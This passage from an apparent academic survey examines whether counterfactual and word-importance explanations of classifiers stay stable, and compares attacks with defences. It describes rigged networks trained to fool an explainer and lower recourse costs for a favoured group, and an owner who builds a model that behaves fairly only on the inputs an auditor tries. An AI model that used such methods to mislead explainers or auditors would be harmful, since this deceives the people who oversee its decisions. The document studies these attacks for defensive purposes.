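An organisation that can choose between explanations is also tempted to pick the most flattering one. In Lakkaraju and Bastani's study of bail decisions, participants found explanations much more acceptable when these left out race and gender, although all the explanations matched the same model about equally well. Requiring stability would not prevent an organisation from choosing this way, because a lender could give every applicant the same flattering explanation.

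Fairness is another reason to want stability. Individual fairness means treating similar people similarly. Artelt and colleagues apply this principle to explanations and conclude that the robustness and individual fairness of counterfactuals are basically the same. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, require only that similar people from different protected groups receive similar explanations. Two people in the same group with nearly identical finances could get opposite advice without breaking this rule, but Artelt and colleagues would consider that unfair.

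Advice can also differ without differing in cost. For example, one applicant might need £5,000 more income and another £5,000 less debt. Popoola and Sheppard separately require that the average cost of acting on an explanation not depend on a person's group. Because of the earlier bound on cost, an exact nearest-counterfactual explainer cannot give two similar refused applicants very different costs, but it can give them very different advice. Whether that is unfair depends on whether similar applicants are entitled to the same advice or only to advice that is equally hard to follow.

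### Why a faithful explanation may have to change

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how a model will behave on related inputs. If the model behaves differently around two nearly identical inputs, an accurate explanation of one may mislead the observer about the other.

In *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) use this possibility to criticise attacks on word-importance explanations. One such attack, ExplainFooler by Sinha and colleagues, changed fewer than 10 percent of the words on average and kept the classifier's prediction. The rank correlation between the explanations fell by more than 20 percent, and Sinha and colleagues concluded that the explanation methods were fragile. Ju and colleagues object that the classifier's reasoning may have changed instead. An unchanged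 prediction is weak evidence of unchanged reasoning, since with two classes even a classifier that reasoned at random would give the same label half the time.

They also show that a model's reasoning can be very unlike a person's. They trained a model on multiple-choice reading questions, then removed the questions and left the passages and answer options. The model chose the same answer as before in 64 percent of cases. If a model can ignore the question, a human reader's judgement that two texts are equivalent is poor evidence that the model treats them as equivalent.

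This contradicts Hancox-Li's expectation that a model processes neighbouring inputs in similar ways. Which view is right may vary by classifier and by pair of inputs. The objection shows that a changed explanation can be correct, but researchers running an attack study would have to examine the classifier to find out how often that happens.

### Adversarial sensitivity

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, base a test on the opposing view. They attack the classifier rather than the explainer, and expect the explanation to change when the classifier's decision does. They reason that the classifier must have reached its two decisions in different ways, so a faithful explainer should give two different explanations. The test uses pairs of similar texts that the classifier labels differently, so that $S(x,x')\ge\theta$ and $\hat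 y(x)\ne\hat y(x')$, where $S$ measures similarity and $\theta$ is a threshold. The explainer's adversarial sensitivity is the average distance between the two texts' word-importance scores over all such pairs. Manna and Sett take the distance from Ivankay and colleagues' attack, but replace Pearson's correlation with a rank correlation that can handle lists containing different words. Unrelated rankings have a distance of 0.5.

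They produced the pairs by substituting synonyms, misspelling words, and changing names, places and numbers. They kept an altered text only if the classifier was at least 70 percent confident in its new label. The table gives their results for a BERT classifier on film-review sentences. SHAP, like LIME, runs the classifier on altered texts, while the other four explainers use gradients. The last column is comprehensiveness, an older test that measures how far the classifier's confidence falls when one deletes the words ranked most important.

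| Explainer | Synonyms | Misspellings | Names and numbers | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| SHAP | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Integrated gradients × input | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.54 |
| Gradient × input | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 0.22 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Gradient | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

The plain gradient explanations barely changed when the decision flipped, which is evidence against their faithfulness. Manna and Sett describe a high score on the test as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. An explainer that ranked the words at random would average about 0.5, far above the plain gradient and close to integrated gradients.

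The highest scores may arise simply because the predicted label flips. A score of 0.86 corresponds to a correlation of −0.72, so the ranking has largely reversed. With two classes, a word that counted towards "negative" counts against "positive", so an explainer that scores words for or against the predicted class will tend to reverse its ranking whenever the label flips, even if the classifier weighs the words much as before. The news articles had four classes, so a flipped label need not reverse the ranking, and every explainer except the plain gradient scored lower on them. This fits the explanation but does not prove it.

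The pairs may also be less alike than they are meant to be. Manna and Sett set a looser limit on word similarity than is usual for TextFooler, whose substitutions human readers had already rated poorly at preserving meaning. Changing names and numbers also rarely flipped a decision, so the results in that column come from comparatively few texts.

The two tests also disagree about gradient × input, which does much better than the plain gradient on adversarial sensitivity but worse on comprehensiveness. This doesn't show which test is wrong, because Ju and colleagues could make any of three explanation methods rank first on measures like comprehensiveness by changing how they deleted or replaced words.

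Adversarial sensitivity applies when the decision changes and input robustness applies when it stays the same, so the two do not conflict. The dispute concerns pairs of inputs that receive the same decision for different reasons. Manna and Sett did not test such pairs or counterfactual explanations, and their measure would need adapting for counterfactuals. Suppose a classifier refuses every applicant with a score below 10. The nearest counterfactuals for applicants at 9.9 and 10.1 both lie at about 10, so the distance between them is almost zero, even though one applicant's score would have to rise and the other's fall. A test for counterfactuals would therefore have to compare the recommended changes as well as the end points. A search found no later replies to Manna and Sett's proposal.

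### Two extreme explainers

Imagine an explainer that answers every negative review with the same glowing text. Its stability ratio is 0, and if the classifier marks that text as positive, every counterfactual is valid. The explainer even satisfies Popoola and Sheppard's main definition of a fair explanation, which requires people with the same task-relevant features to have the same distribution of explanations whatever their group. But someone could replace the classifier with a completely different one and the explainer would return the same text. A reader learns that one particular text is positive and nothing about the review in question. (Polyjuice writes its sentences without the classifier, so some of its stability could be of this kind.)

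The other extreme is an explainer that always finds the nearest counterfactual. On the line between 0 and 10, it sends neighbours at 4.9 and 5.1 in opposite directions. An observer who knows the explainer is exact can infer from the answer for 4.9 that the classifier refuses everyone between 0 and 9.8, because any accepted point in that range would have been nearer. The answer for 5.1 implies that it refuses everyone between 0.2 and 10. Both inferences are correct and almost the same, so the two answers give nearly the same information about the classifier even though the advice reverses.

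Fokkema and colleagues describe a more natural case, an automated check that accepts a profile picture only if the person's brightness differs enough from the background's. The smallest fix is to darken the person if they are slightly darker than the background and to lighten them if they are slightly lighter. Two almost identical photographs can therefore get opposite advice that is right for each.

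### Which changes are failures?

These cases differ in whether the explanation changed and whether the classifier behaves differently around the two inputs. The table assumes both inputs receive the same decision.

| | Classifier behaves alike around both inputs | Classifier behaves differently |
|---|---|---|
| **Explanation stays the same** | No failure, unless the explainer ignores the classifier | Failure of the explainer if the advice is wrong or needlessly costly for one input |
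| **Explanation changes** | Failure of the explainer if it missed a cheaper counterfactual; otherwise an arbitrary choice | No failure of the explainer if both answers are correct; the inconsistency is in the classifier |

An attack study that compares only the explanations, as El Zini and Awad's did, can identify the row but not the column. Finding the column means testing each counterfactual around the other input. For the "slow" and "sluggish" reviews in the invented restaurant example, the test could go as follows:

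1. Confirm that the classifier marks both reviews as negative.
2. Make each edit in the other review. Changing "sluggish" to "quick" reproduces the first counterfactual, so it must work. Changing "small" to "generous" while leaving "slow" in place produces a new text, and the classifier might still mark it as negative.
3. Repeat this with several paraphrases of each review, keeping "slow" in one set and "sluggish" in the other, so that the result doesn't depend on one sentence.
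4. If both edits work around both reviews, compare their costs.

Suppose that mentioning generous portions changes the classifier's label to positive for nine of ten "sluggish" reviews but only two of ten "slow" ones. The classifier then treats the two words differently, and the changed explanation has revealed a real inconsistency. The explanation still did not have to change, because the explainer could have suggested quick service for both reviews. If mentioning generous portions works for nine of ten reviews in both sets, the classifier treats the words alike, and the explainer has only switched between two edits of equal size.

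When there are two classes and a numerical distance, the cost comparison can prove that the explainer made a mistake. The counterfactual $A(x)$ is also valid for $x'$, so an exact explainer can never make

$$d(x',A(x'))-d(x',A(x))$$

positive. For the applicant at 2.1 in the earlier hill-climbing example, the difference is 7.9 − 2.1 = 5.8, which exposes the mistake. For the applicant at 5.1 under exact search, it is 4.9 − 5.1 = −0.2, so there is no sign of one.

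The test is weaker when the explanation stays the same, because there is only one edit to swap. Finding a hidden difference then requires trying other edits, such as those from a second explainer, and even many trials cannot prove that no difference exists. Popoola and Sheppard outline how an owner could build a model that behaves fairly on every input an auditor tries and unfairly elsewhere.

### What does a lender owe the applicant?

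An applicant whose explainer missed an easier counterfactual should at least receive the easier advice. If she has already followed the harder advice, a correction will not give back her effort, so there is a case for checking how much effort the advice requires before anyone acts on it.

If the explainer was faithful and the classifier was inconsistent, the applicant's complaint is about the decision rule. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* calls accountability perhaps the core motivation for explaining models, since people need explanations to hold a company responsible when its model fails. Smoothing the advice would hide the evidence she needs to contest the decision. The lender owes her a justification for treating her differently from her neighbour, or a new decision if it has none.

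The hardest case is when the explainer chooses arbitrarily between two counterfactuals at nearly the same distance. Neither the explainer nor the classifier has made a mistake, but distance only approximates effort. A parent who cannot work longer hours may be able to pay off a debt, and advice to earn more is useless to her even if it is correct. Hancox-Li's point about withheld information applies directly here, so the lender should tell her that another route exists. *Fair Recourse for All* (2026) lets people specify which features they are willing to change, which would give her some control over the choice.

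This may not make her trust the lender more. Hancox-Li notes that when Lakkaraju and Bastani gave people a tool for exploring different explanations, most did not trust it. Popoola and Sheppard argue that people in every group should be equally able to understand, contest and act on an explanation, but no existing metric measures this. Artelt and colleagues left it to future psychological research to study how people experience the fairness of explanations and whether their own measure captures that experience.

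## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

If an explainer misses an easier counterfactual or switches arbitrarily between two, its operator can change the search, return several answers, or retrain the classifier. Researchers have tried all of these, mostly on numerical tabular data. Few measured robustness to input changes, so a method described as "robust" may do little against a semantic attack.

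### Starting the search somewhere else

Slack and colleagues' rigged classifier exploits an explainer that starts its search at the applicant's own data. As defences, they tested three other starting points: the average of the accepted examples, a random point, and the applicant's data with Gaussian noise of variance 1 added to every feature. The perturbation $\delta$ differs between these tests, so they evidently trained new rigged networks for them. Retraining makes the tests demanding because it lets the attacker adapt to the defence. The table gives the results for Wachter's method on the crime data.

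| Start of the search | Favoured group's cost | Cost with δ | Reduction | Accuracy of the rigged network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's own data | 35.31 | 1.76 | 20.1× | 80.9% |
| Average accepted example | 42.3 | 2.50 | 16.9× | 81.4% |
| Random point | 15.7 | 3.79 | 4.3× | 80.2% |
| Own data plus noise | 10.3 | 8.59 | 1.2× | 75.3% |

The noise shifts the 99 features by a total of about 79, while $\delta$ in that test totalled 0.36. The owner can no longer predict where the search will begin, so such a small $\delta$ has little influence on where it ends.

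The rigged network is 75.3 percent accurate, but an honest owner could keep the ordinary network, which is 81.2 percent accurate. The drop therefore hurts the attacker, and an auditor might notice it, although Slack and colleagues describe it as a drawback of the noise. It may also be specific to Wachter's method, since the rigged networks for the sparse variant and prototypes stayed about 80 percent accurate with the noisy start.

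A noisy start may also raise the cost of recourse for applicants. With prototypes, the protected group's average cost was 22.35 from the usual start and 64.63 from a noisy one. With the sparse variant, the cost fell from 54.16 to 4.80. The figures also come from different networks, so the noise may not be the only cause. A completely random start made the attack on the sparse variant stronger, raising the cost reduction it achieved from 2.3 to 7.4 times.

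Slack and colleagues' German Credit results do not support their claim that noise is the most consistently effective of the three starts. The printed reductions with noise were 1.26 to 1.38 times, and a random start had a lower figure for all three explainers they compared. Some of those figures are also doubtful. For the sparse variant with noise, the printed costs of 3.24 and 1.26 give a reduction of 2.6 times, not the printed 1.26.

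These tests compare average costs, not the advice itself. A random start makes the explainer harder to manipulate, but it doesn't make the explanations more consistent, because the same applicant can get different advice on two runs. Running the search from many starts and keeping the nearest valid counterfactual would reduce this randomness, but it would take more computation and would not remove the jumps that even an exact search makes.

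### Restricting the search or the model

Slack and colleagues also removed features from the search, ten at a time, until 59 of the 99 remained. The attack on Wachter's method weakened as more features were removed, while accuracy changed little. But applicants may lose an easier way to change the decision if it depends on a removed feature. For example, an explainer that could edit only the words about service in a restaurant review would give the restaurant very stable advice, but would never mention the portions.

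Smaller networks were also harder to rig. Cutting the network to a quarter of its parameters made the attack much less effective, but accuracy fell from 80 to 72 percent. An honest owner's network would probably lose some of this accuracy too, because a smaller network can represent fewer patterns.

An auditor could instead keep the choice of explainer secret, since the owner has to train against a particular one. Slack and colleagues doubt that this is realistic, because agencies often publish their tests, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does. Secrecy would also offer little protection against an applicant who rewords her own application, because she can compare the answers without knowing which explainer produced them.

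### Returning several counterfactuals

On the line where the classifier refuses everyone between 0 and 10, applicants at 4.9 and 5.1 get opposite advice because the explainer shows each of them only one exit from that range. If it showed both exits to both applicants, their explanations would be identical. Leofante and Potyka turn this idea into a guarantee.

Their exhaustive explainer returns every counterfactual that is at most a tolerance $\tau$ farther away than the nearest one. Let $D(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to its nearest counterfactual $A(x)$, and let $x'$ be a second input with the same decision. Then

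$$d(x',A(x))\;\le\; d(x,x')+D(x)\;\le\; 2\,d(x,x')+D(x').$$

If $x$ and $x'$ are less than $\tau/2$ apart, $A(x)$ lies within the tolerance for $x'$ and appears in both sets. A change this small therefore cannot remove the easiest advice from the list.

Leofante and Potyka compare two sets by matching each point to its nearest neighbour in the other set, as in their test of DiCE, but here they take the largest distance in each direction and average the two. With a tolerance of 0.5, the applicant at 4.9 receives all points from −0.5 to 0 and from 10 to 10.3. The applicant at 5.1 receives all points from −0.3 to 0 and from 10 to 10.5. The sets are 0.2 apart, as are the inputs, so the stability ratio is 1, compared with 50 when each applicant received a single answer.

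The jump remains, though. An applicant at 4.75 still sees the exit at 10, which is exactly 0.5 farther away than the exit at 0. At 4.74, the exit at 10 drops off the list. By the same measure, the two sets are 5 apart while the inputs differ by only 0.01, a ratio of 500. Leofante and Potyka accept this weaker guarantee because only counterfactuals near the edge of the tolerance can vanish. An attacker could still remove an alternative that suits the applicant better than the nearest one.

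The exhaustive set can also be infinite, and many of its members differ only trivially. Leofante and Potyka therefore build a shorter list by adding candidates one at a time and skipping any that are too similar to those already on it. They report that this method is more robust and faster than DiCE. The theoretical guarantee covers only the exhaustive set, so the evidence for the shorter list's robustness is experimental.

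Asking an explainer for several counterfactuals is not a sufficient defence. DiCE does this, and Slack and colleagues' attack still worked on it. If a hill-climbing search misses the nearest counterfactual, a longer list may omit it too. A long list also takes more effort to read, and it gives anyone trying to evade a hate-speech filter more ways to do so.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training, the standard defence for classifiers, replaces each training example with the worst nearby version of it:

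$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\,y_i\big).$$

The classifier learns to give the same answer throughout a region of radius $\epsilon$. This makes recourse harder, because a counterfactual has to lie outside that region.

Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, measured how adversarial training affects the cost of recourse on credit, income and bail data. They trained logistic regressions and neural networks with $\epsilon$ between 0 and 0.3, then ran four explainers, including Wachter's method and the latent explainer C-CHVAE. Recourse always cost more on the adversarially trained networks, and the difference grew with $\epsilon$, though the paper shows its size only in plots. The theorems give only upper bounds on the difference, so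 the evidence that robust classifiers increase the cost of recourse comes from the experiments.

Validity also fell, to zero on average above $\epsilon=0.2$, meaning that the explainers found no counterfactual that worked. The searches had limited resources, so this does not prove that no counterfactual existed. If the classifier accepts anyone, that person's data is a counterfactual for everyone it refuses, although it may be far away or impossible to reach.

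Some of the lost recourse may not have been worth keeping. Advice to claim two more pets, for example, is easy to follow, and a robust classifier should stop rewarding it. Krishna and colleagues measured distance and validity, so we cannot tell from their results whether the lost advice was of this kind or useful.

They also did not measure input robustness, which adversarial training could raise or lower. If it widened the refused region on the line from 10 to 12, the share of refused applicants whom a shift of 0.2 could redirect would fall from 4 to 3.3 percent, but the counterfactuals of those applicants would jump by 12 instead of 10. A robust classifier also gives an attacker targeting the explainer more wordings to choose from, because fewer wordings flip the decision. With such a classifier, the attacker in the restaurant example might have been able to try "unhurried" on the explainer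 as well.

### Training with counterfactuals

*Counterfactual Training*, a method published in January 2026, uses an explainer while the classifier is still learning. For a sample of training examples, it searches for counterfactuals by gradient descent and uses both the finished result $c$ and an unfinished one, $c_\epsilon$, in which no feature has changed by more than $\epsilon$. Training then minimises

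$$\mathcal{L}(x,y)+\lambda_1\big(s(c)-s(x^+)\big)+\lambda_2\,\mathcal{L}(c_\epsilon,y)+\lambda_3R,$$

where $x^+$ is a real example of the desired class and $s$ is the classifier's raw score for that class. The second term lowers the score of counterfactuals relative to real examples, so that unrealistic ones stop working. The third treats the unfinished counterfactual as an adversarial example that should keep its original label. $R$ stops the scores from growing too large.

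The experiments compare this with ordinary training on nine datasets, four of them synthetic. The table gives the results for the other five. Implausibility is the average distance from a counterfactual to real examples of the desired class. The cost column covers searches that could not change certain features, such as age.

| Dataset | Change in implausibility | Change in cost | Validity with ordinary training | Validity with counterfactual training |
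|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult income | −0.2% (not significant) | −4.0% (not significant) | 99% | 68% |
| California housing | −10.7% | −44.2% | 100% | 100% |
| Credit card default | −10.1% | +18.2% | 100% | 72% |
| Give Me Some Credit | −10.7% | −66.0% | 100% | 94% |
| Handwritten digits | −6.4% | +35.1% | 100% | 100% |

Across all nine datasets, implausibility fell by an average of 15.6 percent and cost by 18.5 percent. The fall in cost concerns searches with fixed features, and this method trains the classifier to rely less on those features, so the result does not contradict Krishna and colleagues. The paper warns that more plausible counterfactuals tend to cost more, and argues that longer searches can restore some of the lost validity.

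The classifiers resisted ordinary adversarial examples much better, mostly without losing accuracy on unaltered data. The exception was Give Me Some Credit, where accuracy fell substantially. Training also takes longer and depends heavily on the settings and the explainer used. REVISE, which searches a latent space, usually improved plausibility less than an explainer designed for faithfulness did, and was more likely to worsen it. This is another reason not to treat latent search as a defence in itself.

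The main experiments did not test whether similar inputs receive similar counterfactuals. Removing unrealistic counterfactuals might leave an attacker fewer alternatives to steer the explainer towards, but the explainer could still switch between realistic ones, such as quick service and generous portions.

### Advice that survives a change in circumstances

Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, address a different problem. A bank promises a loan if the applicant saves a certain amount more. By the time she has done so, her working hours have fallen slightly, and the classifier refuses her again. They therefore look for the cheapest change $\theta$ that works for everyone in a set $B(x)$ of similar people. Leaving aside effects of one feature on another, the condition is

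$$h(x'+\theta)=1\quad\text{for all }x'\in B(x),$$

where $h=1$ means acceptance. In their full version, a perturbation to one feature can affect others, so a rise in income also raises savings.

They prove that, under common assumptions, ordinary minimum-cost recourse always fails this test, however small the set. It moves the applicant just past the decision boundary, so a slight setback can move her back across it.

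For a linear classifier, the remedy is to aim at a boundary shifted by a safety margin. In the earlier example with weights $(3,4)$, the smallest change was $(0.6,0.8)$, with length 1. Protecting against every shift of length 0.1 requires $(0.66,0.88)$, with length 1.1. With other classifiers, the increase can be much larger. Even if everyone has ordinary recourse, robust recourse may not exist for anyone, for example if the accepted regions are too narrow to contain a whole set of similar people.

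If two wordings of a review both belong to $B(x)$, the guarantee ensures that an edit recommended for one also works in the other, but the explainer may still recommend a different edit for each. On the line, protection against shifts of 0.2 sends the applicant at 4.9 to −0.2 and the one at 5.1 to 10.2. Both recommendations are now safer, but the stability ratio has risen from 50 to 52.

In a workshop version of the paper, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that one action valid for all similar people is better than several diverging actions that take similar effort, because a person can commit to it with more confidence. Leofante and Potyka's lists instead offer several routes. An explainer could combine the two approaches by checking that each route on a list tolerates small changes, although the added safety margin would make every route take more effort.

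Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also train classifiers to behave more linearly near each input and to depend more on features that people can change. This makes robust recourse easier to find. It might help a hill-climbing explainer by removing small dips in the score, but the search could still end at either of two distant boundaries.

### Mishaps and retrained classifiers

*On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations*, by Virgolin and Fracaros, studies mishaps that occur while someone is acting on the advice. It separates the features the person should change from those that should stay the same. For example, an applicant might get a smaller raise than she needs, or she might get the full raise but lose savings to a car repair. Robustness was easier to achieve for the features to be changed. When the search accounted for mishaps, recovering from them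 took much less effort.

These mishaps happen after the explainer has given its recommendation, whereas a semantic attack changes the input beforehand. For a restaurant, this kind of protection might mean that "fairly quick" service still produces a positive review, but it would not determine whether the explainer recommends quicker service or larger portions.

The largest group of methods guards against retraining. ROAR, by Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju, looks for the counterfactual that requires the least effort while staying valid under the worst permitted change to the classifier. Work on robustness to retraining has continued into 2026. A semantic attack leaves the classifier unchanged, so ROAR's guarantee does not cover it.

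A safety margin protects each counterfactual against retraining, but it does not make the counterfactuals of similar applicants agree, and it may even make a redirected explanation more extreme. If the explainer goes 1 unit past the boundaries at 0 and 10 on the line, applicants at 4.9 and 5.1 are sent to −1 and 11. Their counterfactuals are then 12 apart instead of 10, which is 60 times the distance between the applicants.

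### What carries over to text

All the experiments above used tabular data, and *Counterfactual Training* also used handwritten digits. That paper cites two related defences for text. Wu and colleagues added sentences generated by Polyjuice to the training data of text classifiers, which became more robust on several tasks. Luu and Inoue's Counterfactual Adversarial Training generates counterfactuals for the training texts that the model is least certain about. Both defences aim to make the classifier's decisions more reliable, but reliable decisions do not guarantee stable explanations.

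Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' condition is hard to check for text because $B(x)$ becomes a set of paraphrases. The short restaurant review has $11^4$, or 14,641, versions if each of its four content words has ten synonyms. A review with twelve such words has more than three trillion, counting only synonym swaps. Testing a sample of these versions could find failures but could not provide the guarantee.

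A simpler option is to replace close synonyms with one standard word before running the classifier and the explainer. "Slow" and "sluggish" would then become the same input and receive the same counterfactual, barring sampling noise. But this would also erase differences that matter, such as the praise a reader might hear in "unhurried", and it wouldn't stop paraphrases of whole sentences.

Returning a varied list of edits looks easier to adapt. MiCE already tests many candidates for each review, and an LLM can write several on request. The explainer could also process a few paraphrases of the input, try each resulting edit in the original wording, and list the different edits that work. At about 15 seconds per film review, running MiCE on the original and nine paraphrases would take about two and a half minutes. None of the studies discussed here tested this, and an attacker who knew the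 procedure could look for wordings that mislead the explainer on most of the paraphrases too.
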